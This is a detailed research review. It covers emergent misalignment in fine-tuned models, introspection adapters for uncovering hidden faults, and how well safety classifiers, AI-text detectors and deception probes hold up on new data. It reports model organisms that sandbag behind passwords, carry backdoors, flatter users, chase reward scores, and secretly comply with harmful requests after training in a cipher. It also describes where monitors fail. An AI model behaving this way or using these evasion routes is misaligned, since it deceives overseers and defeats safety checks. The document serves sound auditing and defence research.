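Models fine-tuned to demonstrate a skill seem most likely to lose refusals, because their makers usually train them on harmless data and may see no reason to include safety examples. HAG-Qwen, which describes hazards for people with visual impairments, is a typical case. It may no longer refuse everything its base model would, which is a particular concern if users can ask it about other subjects. HARC should be less likely to lose refusals, because its training is meant to strengthen them. Lost refusals matter little in a detector that only produces labels, but they could matter a lot if somebody merged the detector into a chatbot.

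Broad changes of character are mainly a risk for model organisms, because their makers deliberately train them to behave badly. In the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, one dataset that taught flattery produced an average score of 0.33, more than twice the score for a dataset of incorrect financial advice. A model organism for flattery, such as cds-jb's spillover-em_sycophancy, could therefore have picked up other faults. This is less of a concern for AuditBench's model that defends inanimate objects, though Gupta and colleagues' results for odd preferences mean that even a harmless quirk could have side effects.

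A detector trained to label harmful text correctly is probably less likely to change character, even after training on thousands of unpleasant examples. As in the teaching version of the insecure code, the harmful material in its training data has an innocent purpose. But detectors are the most likely to lose skills. HarmThoughts-3B learned to answer every prompt with one of 16 labels, which is close to the multiple-choice training that left other models unable to answer normally. This isn't a problem when it is labelling sentences, but if asked to explain a decision, it might produce another label or a poor explanation.

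When a sandbagging model does poorly on a task, a user without the password can't easily tell whether it is sandbagging or has lost the skill.

### When narrow training stays narrow

Side effects are common, but several experiments found little or none. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any of the 13 datasets that Domingues and colleagues tried. They suspect this is because of its unusual design, which let their adapters reach the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. If so, fine-tuning it another way might change it more. GPT-4o-mini became safer when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards to the process. Researchers who train a downloadable model themselves don't automatically get those safeguards.

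Researchers have also found ways to reduce the broad effect. Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model further on good examples, and 200 were enough to remove the misalignment their test could detect. Kaczér and colleagues compared methods for preventing the problem during the original fine-tuning, before a model is released.

The best overall method was to add a small number of ordinary, helpful answers, equal to 5% of the training data. The researchers picked answers that were much more predictable to an aligned model than to deliberately misaligned ones, and left out refusals because those made the model less coherent. This reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3% on average. A second method reduced it slightly more, by 96.6%. It artificially activates an "evil" persona during training, so that the weights don't need to shift towards it, and then switches it off.

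The second method has a serious drawback for somebody making a model organism, though. The Qwen model trained on bad legal advice normally gave misaligned answers to 22.7% of legal questions. The artificial persona reduced this to 3.9%, removing most of the fault that the researcher wanted to study, while the added examples left it almost unchanged at 21.7%. The persona method also stopped a smaller model from improving at mathematics through reinforcement learning. A third method, which penalises the model for moving away from its base, prevented it from learning arithmetic with swapped symbols but didn't hurt its ability to answer questions in Faroese.

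A remedy can also hide the problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good chat. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but when they told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. Models trained on 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% ordinary recipes behaved normally unless a question mentioned fishing or the sea.

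Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when it had to write in the Python format, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. Dubiński and colleagues also found more misalignment than had been apparent in one of Betley's control groups, the models trained on the teaching version of the insecure code. When the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The code's apparent teaching purpose does seem to help, but not equally in every model.

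Half of the conversations that Sheshadri and colleagues used to train AuditBench's transcript-based models were ordinary chat. If any of those models have developed wider faults, the ordinary chat may have hidden them in the same way. They would be easiest to find with prompts that resemble the other half of the training data, which is public.

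## How does an introspection adapter behave outside its training conditions?

Searching for a hidden fault with prompts is slow when the user doesn't know what the fault is. It is quicker to attach an introspection adapter to the fine-tuned model and ask the model whether it behaves in any unusual ways. Shenoy and colleagues released such adapters in April 2026 and tested them on several kinds of model that were not in the training set. The adapters exposed some faults that earlier tools had missed, but they also led models to report faults they didn't have. They are therefore much better for suggesting what to test than for deciding whether a model is safe.

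### How the training works

An earlier version of the method failed when the task changed. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two adapters, one trained to make a model name a topic it had a hidden bias towards, and the other to make a model summarise news stories it had learned. An AI judge scored how well the answers matched the truth, from 1 to 5. With a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, the topic adapter scored 4.76 on hidden topics but 1.25 on news, and the news adapter scored 4.22 on news but 1.22 on topics. Using the wrong adapter worked about as well as using none. Hiding the topic behind an unfamiliar kind of trigger barely lowered the topic adapter's score, so it could handle new details within the same task.

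Shenoy and colleagues used a larger base model, more varied training data and an extra stage of training against false reports. They think the larger model helped most. For the main experiments they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into model organisms of eight types, 682 in all:

| Type | Models | Example of what a model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
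| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors, but only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always recommends the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Harm hidden among quirks | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, with harmless oddities as a distraction |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only if given a password |

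Because they chose each behaviour themselves, they could write the correct confession in advance. Each training example combines a model, a question x, such as whether it has any peculiarities, and the correct answer y. The training program takes the base model M, adds the adapter Δᵢ that gave model i its behaviour, and puts the introspection adapter A on top. It then adjusts only A, to minimise

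L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

where E is the average over the models and questions. A is the same for every model while Δᵢ changes. A single stock confession would be wrong for nearly all of the models, so A has to make use of the differences between them.

The correct answers describe what the training data was meant to teach. Some of the models with rare quirks never showed their quirk in tests, but Shenoy and colleagues trained on them anyway, after finding that leaving them out made little difference. A user can therefore learn from a correct report what someone tried to teach the model, but not how often the model does it.

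The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Shenoy and colleagues set aside 10% of the behaviours, collected the adapter's reports on the models with those behaviours, and had an AI judge score each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy. The better report in a pair had to score at least 7 and beat the other by at least 2 points. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. This stage raised the rate of correct reports on both familiar and unfamiliar models.

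The adapter probably doesn't teach the model much about itself. In a test on Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer did 68.9% as well as the full rank-16 adapter on every layer. Such a small adapter has little room to store knowledge, so most of the information must already be in the fine-tuned model, and the adapter helps bring it into the answer. Shenoy and colleagues avoid claiming that this is introspection in a strict sense.

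The Llama version fits the Llama-based AuditBench models, and a version for Qwen3-14B would fit spillover-em_sycophancy. Neither fits HarmThoughts-3B or HAG-Qwen, which have different base models. Anyone who wanted to use an introspection adapter on those would first have to create hundreds of model organisms, or at least dozens, and train a new adapter on them.

### From familiar faults to unfamiliar ones

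Most of the scores below are reporting rates or success rates. The reporting rate, which Shenoy and colleagues call the verbalization rate, is the share of answers to a fixed set of questions that explicitly describe the behaviour the model learned. The success rate is how often an AI system that reads many such answers identifies the behaviour in at least one of several guesses.

The reporting rate drops sharply on models unlike those used in training. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-14B, without DPO, on different numbers of behaviour types. On new models with behaviours of the training types, the rate rose from 20.5% with one type to 64.4% with seven. On the AuditBench models, which had been trained not to confess, it rose from 1.9% with one type to 10.0% with five and then levelled off. Adding more behaviour types of the same sort may therefore not be enough to close the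 gap, at least for a model of this size.

The Llama adapter did much better. AuditBench comes with an AI investigator that chats with a model, uses whatever auditing tool it has and makes ten guesses about the fault. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internal activity. The adapter drew at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models. The six-point lead is useful, but the investigator still missed the fault in about two out of five attempts.

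**Covertly trained models.** An attacker can use a company's fine-tuning service to teach a model a cipher and then train it, in that cipher, to answer harmful requests. The training data looks harmless or unreadable, and the finished model behaves normally in plain English. Shenoy and colleagues built nine such models, each with a different cipher. They attached the adapter to each model and asked all nine the same questions, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed the answers into five guesses. With five attempts per model, 26 of 45 attempts succeeded (57.8%), including at least one for seven of the nine models.

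The reports described a model that complied with requests it should refuse, but did not mention the cipher that triggered this. Goel and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained adapters to reveal the secret code that triggered a hidden behaviour. The adapters recovered none of the 100 codes on any of five base models. A company that sees a report of the harm without the trigger knows it should investigate, but may find nothing wrong when it tests the model in ordinary English.

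In one list of guesses that counted as a success, the first guess was that the model downplays medical emergencies, a common false report from this adapter. The second guess, that the model carries out requests without questioning their ethics, was correct. The fourth was that it refuses harmful requests, though inconsistently. An investigator who didn't know the answer would have had to test all of these, and might well have started with a wrong one.

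In this scenario the company runs the training itself and holds the weights. The tool can fail if the supplier of the weights is hostile, a case Shenoy and colleagues did not intend it to cover. People who download a fine-tune from a stranger can't rule that case out, so a clean report should reassure them less than it would reassure the company.

Without the adapter, the answers of the Llama replication of Anthropic's auditing-game model revealed two of its 52 reward-seeking habits over 100 questions. With the adapter, they revealed 16, including one that the model's makers had never trained in directly. This is a good result for an adapter that had learned to report one behaviour per model, but the answers never mentioned that the model was trying to get high scores. Training away the 16 reported habits would leave the other 36 and the aim behind them.

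Shenoy and colleagues also tested two of the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging models, which hide their underperformance. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to give reliable results on these models. For this test they used a different adapter, whose training set included the 28 sandbagging models, because they had found that including them helped. The two new models were therefore closer to the adapter's training data than they might seem.

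The reports still got the details wrong. A typical one described a model that would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless it had a password, a pattern copied from the training examples. Shenoy and colleagues therefore counted any claim of deliberate underperformance. Such claims appeared in 33.0% of responses from the two sandbagging models and in 15.8% of responses from comparable AuditBench models, which don't sandbag.

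The difference is informative, but a single claim of underperformance is weak evidence that a model is sandbagging. At these rates, if one model in ten were a sandbagger, one such claim would raise the chance that a given model is one from 10% to about 19%. Asking a hundred questions helps less than it might appear to, because a model that produces one false claim may produce many. Shenoy and colleagues also point out that the adapter might be reacting to some other similarity between the sandbagging models and its training set. They had no harmless fine-tune of the Llama model to use as a control.

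An introspection adapter learns to describe what fine-tuning has added, but it can also make a model report faults that were already in its base, though less often. Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as bases. For each one, they fine-tuned the base further to create new model organisms, then trained an adapter on those organisms without mentioning the original fault. With the adapter, the two bases reported their own faults in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with none before. When later fine-tuning introduced the same faults, the rates were 22% and 26%.

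These adapters were trained on only two types of model and without DPO, so a fuller version might do better. The gap is still a reason for caution, because a user who gets no report of a fault that Llama had before fine-tuning shouldn't conclude that the fine-tuned model is free of it.

### What it reports when there is nothing to find

Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapters have a high false positive rate. On a model with none of the behaviours seen in training, an adapter tends to produce reports of behaviours from its training set. The problem is especially bad on the original base model, where many of the reported faults are examples that the adapter learned.

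The training probably explains this. All eight types of model, even the benign ones, had some behavior to report, so "nothing unusual" was never the right answer. DPO trained the adapter to favor true confessions over false ones, but not to favor confessing nothing. When a model provides little evidence of its behavior, repeating a confession from the training set is therefore a reasonable response by the standards of that training.

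The headline scores count only correct guesses, so they don't show the problem. An investigator on AuditBench can make nine wrong guesses and one right one and still receive a full score. This is fair in a benchmark where every model has a fault. A person checking an ordinary download doesn't know whether it has a fault, and would need to know how often the adapter reports a fault in a model that has none.

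Making the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour may also make it miss more real cases. Shenoy and colleagues compared Llama adapters whose training sets included or left out the models with benign roles. For AuditBench's more clearly misaligned behaviours, the average reporting rate was 40.5% without the benign models and 25.6% with them. The researchers suspect that training on a large block of well-behaved models taught the adapter not to predict harm. They suggest training on many more types, with fewer models of each, and letting the adapter abstain.

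Asking narrower questions might also help. In a side experiment, an adapter trained partly on yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a particular behaviour reached more than 90% accuracy on such questions. This could suit someone who already suspects a specific fault, but the user still has to think of the fault before asking about it.

### An outside test on eight models

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) independently measured the released adapter's misses and false reports. They applied it to eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B: seven with a hidden behaviour and a control trained on 3,300 ordinary human-written answers. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the behaviour.

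The results were erratic across the eight models, three of which scored below 0.10. A model that slips French phrases into its English answers got a perfect score of 1.00, but one that switches entirely to French after a code word got 0.00. Of two other behaviours from the adapter's own family of training data, one scored 1.00 and the other close to zero.

The two perfect scores may also come from the adapter repeating descriptions it had learned in training. When Kutsyk and Zieliński reran the data split with the default settings in the published code, both behaviours fell in the adapter's training set, though they couldn't confirm that the released file used those settings.

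Whether the adapter works can depend on the LoRA settings used to fine-tune the model as well as on the behaviour the model learned. When Kutsyk and Zieliński retrained the French-phrases model with different LoRA settings, the adapter's score fell from nearly perfect to almost zero, although the base model and the behaviour were the same. People who download a fine-tune often don't know what settings its maker used, and few would guess that they matter here.

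When an adapter misses a model's real behaviour, the model may still confidently describe behaviour it doesn't have. This happened in at least 99% of answers from the French-switching model and another model the adapter missed, and in 59% of answers across all eight models. The only behaviour to report in the control model was a tendency to give thorough answers. The model mentioned this in response to 55% of the questions without an adapter and 36% with it, and most of the wrong answers described invented quirks. A user would have learned more about that model by asking it without the adapter.

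Kutsyk and Zieliński are promoting a rival method, which trains a separate adapter for each model under investigation, using that model's own fine-tuning data. It had an average score of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and invented behaviours in 29% of answers. By the AI judge's labels, the introspection adapter invented behaviours twice as often, but when independent raters rechecked those labels, its rate was only 1.3 to 1.7 times as high. The introspection adapter did better in one case, where a model had learned to answer with the names of cities that used to be German, such as Danzig, and had then become preoccupied with German nationalism in general. It described that wider preoccupation more often than the rival method did. The rival method also needs the fine-tuning data, which many releases don't include.

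This test used a 14-billion-parameter model, and Shenoy and colleagues found that introspection adapters work better on larger ones. The adapter for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model might miss fewer behaviors and report fewer false ones, but nobody has published a comparable test of it with a harmless control.

A small, preliminary experiment from August 2026 used the released Llama files and first tested how easily a user could cause a false report. Many programs let a user write the first few words of the model's answer, and a misleading opening sharply reduced the rate of correct confessions. On the unmodified base model, even a neutral opening led to a false confession. The same thing happened without the adapter, so the adapter isn't the only cause.

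The experimenters also checked whether the adapter changes a model's other answers. When they asked about controversial subjects, they saw no sign that it made the model's apparent values worse, but they suspected that it suppresses a fault while the model is reporting it. If they are right, someone who tests the model with the adapter attached could see better behaviour than customers will get without it.

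### Side effects that nobody planted

In all of these tests, someone had deliberately given the model its fault or at least knew what the fault was. Most people who worry about a fine-tune are concerned that harmless training has weakened its safeguards. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tried the method on that problem. They trained new adapters rather than testing the released one, so their results don't show how well the released adapter would do.

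The researchers downloaded 213 adapters from Hugging Face, 121 for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Google's Gemma 3 12B. Judging by their names, the adapters were trained for tasks ranging from answering medical questions to talking like a pirate. Some were research fine-tunes, including one apparently trained on insecure code.

Yoshida and colleagues gave every fine-tune and both base models 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories: violence, hate, illegal goods, non-violent crime, child abuse, cyberattacks, privacy, fraud, misinformation, financial harm, sexual content, copyright and politics. An AI judge rated each answer from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance. If P is the set of prompts in category c, and R(p, M) is the rating of model M's answer to prompt p, the model's score in that category is the average

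e(M, c) = (1/|P|) Σ R(p, M)

and the shift score is the difference between the fine-tune and its base:

Δe = e(fine-tune, c) − e(base, c)

A positive shift means that the fine-tune complies more fully with harmful requests. Yoshida and colleagues called a fine-tune "largely unchanged" if its shift was between −0.08 and 0.08, "slightly" safer or riskier if the shift was beyond that range but no more than 0.60 in either direction, and "substantially" safer or riskier if it was larger.

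These labels are more reliable in categories with more prompts. Violence has 327 prompts, so the ratings have to rise by about 26 points in total before a model counts as riskier. Politics has only 20, so a two-point rise on one prompt is enough, and the label can change because the judge rated a single answer inconsistently.

In many categories, the fine-tunes were riskier on average than their base models. For Qwen, the average increases were relatively large in misinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. In copyright, both model families became safer on average. Individual fine-tunes often differed from each other by more than the average shift, so a user can infer little about a particular fine-tune from its base model and the category.

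Yoshida and colleagues then trained introspection adapters to state how a model's safety had changed in a given category. They used nine categories for training and held back the last four. They also held back 12 Qwen and 9 Gemma fine-tunes for the final test, and made sure no Hugging Face account had models in both the training and test sets. The table shows how often each method correctly said "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier", with Qwen first and Gemma second.

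| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% / 33.3% | 33.3% / 33.3% | 33.3% / 33.3% |
| Always giving the commonest training label | 64.6% / 53.7% | 43.7% / 45.0% | 48.4% / 51.0% |
| Asking the fine-tune directly | 12.9% / 29.4% | 26.7% / 23.2% | 22.3% / 31.8% |
| Probe reading internal activity | 66.4% / 50.9% | 64.8% / 64.7% | 45.0% / 47.1% |
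| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% / 52.7% | 62.1% / 60.9% | 47.0% / 43.6% |
| Redesigned adapter | 72.6% / 60.6% | 66.9% / 61.2% | 56.3% / 51.9% |

When both the model and the category were new, the standard adapter was slightly less accurate than a program that always gives the same answer. It succeeded most clearly with new categories on models used in its training. That result rarely applies to a fine-tune someone has just downloaded, because the adapter won't have been trained on that model.

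Accuracy understates the adapter's performance a little, because a program that always says "riskier" can score well without ever recognising a safer model. When each of the three labels counts equally (macro F1), the standard adapter scored 33.8 out of 100 on new models and 36.7 on new categories, compared with 21.7 and 22.5 for the constant answer. It had learned something about the shifts, but not enough to be right more often than the constant answer. Asking directly also scored poorly partly because the scoring program marked an answer wrong unless it contained exactly one of the five set phrases, such as "slightly safer".

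The redesigned adapter changes what the introspection part can see. In the standard design, a layer of the fine-tuned model produces

h = W₀x + Δh + BAx

where Δh is what the fine-tuning adds and BAx is what the introspection adapter adds. The matrices A and B work only on the layer's input x. Later layers receive traces of earlier fine-tuning in x, but the adapter never gets the fine-tuning's contribution separately. The new design feeds it W₀x and Δh as two distinct inputs. This seems a sensible change for a tool that has to describe a difference.

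On new models and categories, the redesigned adapter beat the constant answer by about eight points for Qwen and one for Gemma. The Gemma result is doubtful because the redesigned adapter's macro F1 was 26.3, compared with 36.7 for the standard adapter. It may have gained accuracy by giving the most common answer more often. The test was also small, with four categories and twelve Qwen models (48 combinations) or nine Gemma models (36). For the standard adapter, changing the random seed in training typically changed accuracy by five to seven points.

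The probe, a much simpler classifier that gives no explanations, was competitive throughout. Yoshida and colleagues accept that the classification results alone don't show a clear practical advantage for introspection adapters. They put more weight on written reports, in which a model describes how its behaviour has changed in a category. A report can convey mixed changes that a label can't, such as a model refusing more politely but still giving away technical details afterwards. Both the standard and redesigned adapters produced better reports than the fine-tunes did on their own, in every combination of old and new models and categories, and the redesigned adapter was consistently better than the standard one.

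The same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the original answers, wrote the reference reports and graded the adapters' reports against them. The grades therefore show how closely an adapter agrees with Luna. Any misjudgement Luna makes consistently would enter the training data, and Luna would then give a good grade to an adapter that repeated it.

An introspection adapter might still save work for people who run a website with thousands of fine-tunes of one base model and need to decide which to examine first. Someone who has downloaded a single fine-tune has less reason to rely on the adapter, because they can run prompts through the fine-tune and its base model themselves, as Yoshida and colleagues did with 1,523 prompts to get their correct answers.

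## Do other released detectors hold up on new data?

Introspection adapters are a recent addition to the many detectors already released. Safety classifiers screen prompts and answers for harmful content, AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, and deception probes read a model's internal activity for signs of lying. Most of these detectors do worse on data unlike their training data, sometimes no better than chance. The ones that transfer well were mostly trained on many versions of the same problem.

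### How new data can differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. Each input x, such as a prompt, has a correct label y, such as "harmful". The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change while the correct label for each input stays the same, as when a detector tested on essays is used on one-line comments.

P(y) changes when the fault becomes rarer or more common. Suppose a company tests a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, then uses it in a service where one prompt in 10,000 is harmful. The classifier may catch the same share of harmful prompts and wrongly flag the same share of harmless ones, but nearly every prompt it flags will now be harmless.

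When the meaning of the label changes, P(y | x) changes, so the same input can have a different correct answer. A message about a colleague's illness could be a privacy violation in a personnel department but unremarkable in a family group chat. Moving the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm, can't fix this because the detector has learned the wrong rule for the new label.

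Detectors are fragile partly because training rewards anything that separates the examples. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, a detector can get a perfect score by recognising the instruction. A test drawn from the same data won't reveal the mistake. When lies appear without the instruction, the cue becomes uninformative or misleading.

### A threshold that misfires

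Even a change in text length can make a detector's threshold unreliable. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) studied Binoculars, an AI-text detector that compares how predictable a passage is to two language models. They set its threshold to wrongly flag 5% of human-written passages 200 tokens long, then ran it on 10-token passages.

The score is an average over tokens, and an average over 10 tokens varies much more than an average over 200. More human-written passages therefore land above the threshold, even though the typical human score hasn't moved. If the scores follow a bell curve, the false positive rate at length n is

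1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

where n₀ is the length used to set the threshold, z is how many standard deviations the threshold was above the average human score at that length, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. For a 5% rate, z is 1.645. At 10 tokens the threshold is only 1.645 × √(10/200) = 0.37 standard deviations above the average, and 36% of a bell curve lies beyond that. The measured rate was 29.4%, apparently because the scores spread out a little less than the formula assumes. Someone who checked 1,000 human-written snippets and expected 50 false alarms would get 294.

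The same mistake can also look like an improvement. A simpler detector, which uses only how predictable the text is to GPT-2, gave short human passages lower scores than longer ones. Its 200-token threshold flagged only 1.0% of the 10-token human passages, but it was also too high to catch much machine text at that length.

Janga and Zhan brought the average false positive rate back to 5% by setting a separate threshold for each passage length, but short passages still contained too little evidence. At 10 tokens, Binoculars then caught 10.5% of machine-written passages and the simpler detector caught 3.7%, fewer than it would have caught by flagging 5% of passages at random. False positive rates also still varied by subject. At 50 tokens, the simpler detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news stories with the same threshold. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector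 report that there isn't enough text at lengths where it catches too little.

### Safety classifiers

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 safety classifiers in eight fields. They extracted over 1,000 specific rules from more than 150 policy documents, including company rules, EU law and guidance from bar associations. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule and similar examples that didn't. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for five of the classifiers.

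| Classifier | Messaging | EU data protection law | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 76.0 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 46.7 | 50.9 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| Omni moderation service (OpenAI) | 22.0 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 0.3 | 59.1 |

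Some of the low scores probably arise because the label means something different in the new data. A company's classifier follows that company's list of harmful content, which may not include insecure code or breaches of data protection law. The classifier may work as intended and still be unsuitable for a bank that needs to enforce its own rules.

Even on social media examples, a familiar domain for the classifiers, on average 70% of what they flagged was unsafe, and they flagged only 48% of the unsafe examples. Half of the test examples were unsafe. Harmful messages are rarer in ordinary traffic, so a smaller share of the flags would be correct there.

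Later versions of Meta's Llama Guard improved on average but not in every category. On Instagram's rules, its average score rose from 29 in the first version to 61 in the fourth, but its hate speech score peaked at 78 in the third and then fell to 73. The 1-billion-weight version of Llama Guard 3 did about as well as a coin toss would on this test, scoring close to 50 in every field and catching about half of the unsafe examples. Its average of 48.5 was higher than the 8-billion-weight version's 42.3, but that comparison is misleading evidence for Kang and colleagues' conclusion that small classifiers can beat larger ones.

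Classifiers trained on chat can fail almost completely on records of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small classifier that scored between 66 and 86 on eight tests of prompts and answers. It scored 9.8 on ATBench, a set of long agent records, and 4.3 on PolicyGuardBench, where the classifier judges an agent's behaviour against a policy supplied with the case. Specialised classifiers also scored poorly outside their speciality. PolicyGuard-4B, for example, scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench but about 7 on ATBench.

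Worse, Qwen3Guard's confidence didn't fall along with its accuracy. The average gap between the two was under 10 percentage points on each of the familiar tests but 49 points on ATBench. A company that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would therefore miss many of the errors.

Pham and colleagues retrained the classifier on 1,000 cases, each presented in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent record. It then scored 66.4 on ATBench and 64.8 on PolicyGuardBench, and its scores on prompts and answers barely changed. The method includes two special training techniques, but ordinary training on the same data produced about 32 of the 45 points gained on average.

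The new ATBench score still needs a false positive rate beside it, because a program that flags everything would score 67 on any test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. The new training data also included agent records, so ATBench tested the classifier on new examples of a kind of record it had already seen in training. Pham and colleagues don't claim that the classifier will work in entirely new fields, and they list other languages among the things that still need checking.

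Safety classifiers can also fail on long prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes for Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of these requests in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. A redesigned probe, which uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, missed only 3% in the very long prompts, although its training data contained only short ones. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts.

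Another design from Kramár and colleagues missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, so a detector can't be judged only by the share of attacks it catches. Because real attacks are rare, they counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the thresholds. The redesigned probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

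### Detectors of AI-written text

OpenAI released a detector for GPT-2 text in 2019 and a classifier for newer models in 2023, but later withdrew the classifier. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, attribute such withdrawals to continuing problems with accuracy and evidence of bias. They tested the GPT-2 detector, which is still available, on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums.

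Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. But when Chambers and Kelley used only longer posts and cut each one to 300 words, the detector still flagged 1.7% of posts from the autism forums, compared with 1.2% of the others. The evidence is indirect, since people who post in an autism forum aren't necessarily autistic, and an AI may have written some of the newer posts. Also, a low false-alarm rate on Reddit wouldn't make the detector useful for catching text from current models, which it wasn't trained to recognise.

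*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study of seven detectors, one of which labelled nearly 98% of English test essays by Chinese students as AI-written. The detectors rarely mislabelled writing by native English speakers. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, later reported a significant gap between native and non-native speakers only for texts below its 300-word minimum.

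*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares manuscripts by non-native speakers before and after professional editing. Each pair has the same author and content, so a change in the score has to come from the wording. Comparisons between groups of writers are harder to interpret because the groups may also write about different things. The full study covers 135,389 pairs from an editing company that employs one of the authors. The table shows false positive rates on manuscripts from 2018–2022, which Park and colleagues treat as human-written because they largely predate ChatGPT.

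| Detector | Wrongly flagged before editing | Wrongly flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag a manuscript and MAGE less likely to, so the two detectors respond to writing style in different ways. All the manuscripts were by non-native speakers, so the table doesn't show whether native speakers' manuscripts would have done better.

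"RoBERTa" here appears to be OpenAI's GPT-2 detector or a closely related model. If so, it flagged under 2% of Reddit posts but 93% of academic manuscripts. The two teams may have set it up differently, but with a gap that large, a false positive rate published for one kind of text is little use for another.

Binoculars had no false positives on these manuscripts, which had a median length of 950 words, after doing badly on Janga and Zhan's 10-token snippets. But the table includes no text known to be machine-written, so a detector that never flagged anything would have done equally well. Janga and Zhan did test machine-written text. With a threshold that allowed about 5% false positives, Binoculars caught 59% of 200-token passages. That is far better than guessing, but it still misses about two in five, and the passages came from two fairly small, old models.

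Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, have also transferred well. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested them on university application essays submitted before ChatGPT came out, and both rarely labelled the essays "AI". Both detectors can also label an essay "mixed". Counting "mixed" essays as AI-written and accepting less confident verdicts made GPTZero's false positive rate about ten times as high, so a university that interprets the output this broadly could accuse many innocent applicants even with a reliable detector.

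### Deception probes

A deception probe usually computes a score by multiplying each number in part of a model's internal activity by a learned weight and adding up the results. Researchers often measure these probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that usually ranks honest answers above lies falls below 0.5.

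Probes often still work when the subject changes. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. Each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies shared a template, so the probe may have learned the template. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used larger and more varied data, and its probes transferred well between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics.

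A new kind of lie is much harder. When a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, probes trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested a 24-billion-weight Mistral model on four kinds of lie. Reading a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, a standard probe scored:

- 0.84 when the model was trying to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it was human
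- 0.56 when it denied knowing the user's gender
- 0.31 when it gave wrong answers to questions in a harmful context
- 0.13 when it falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous

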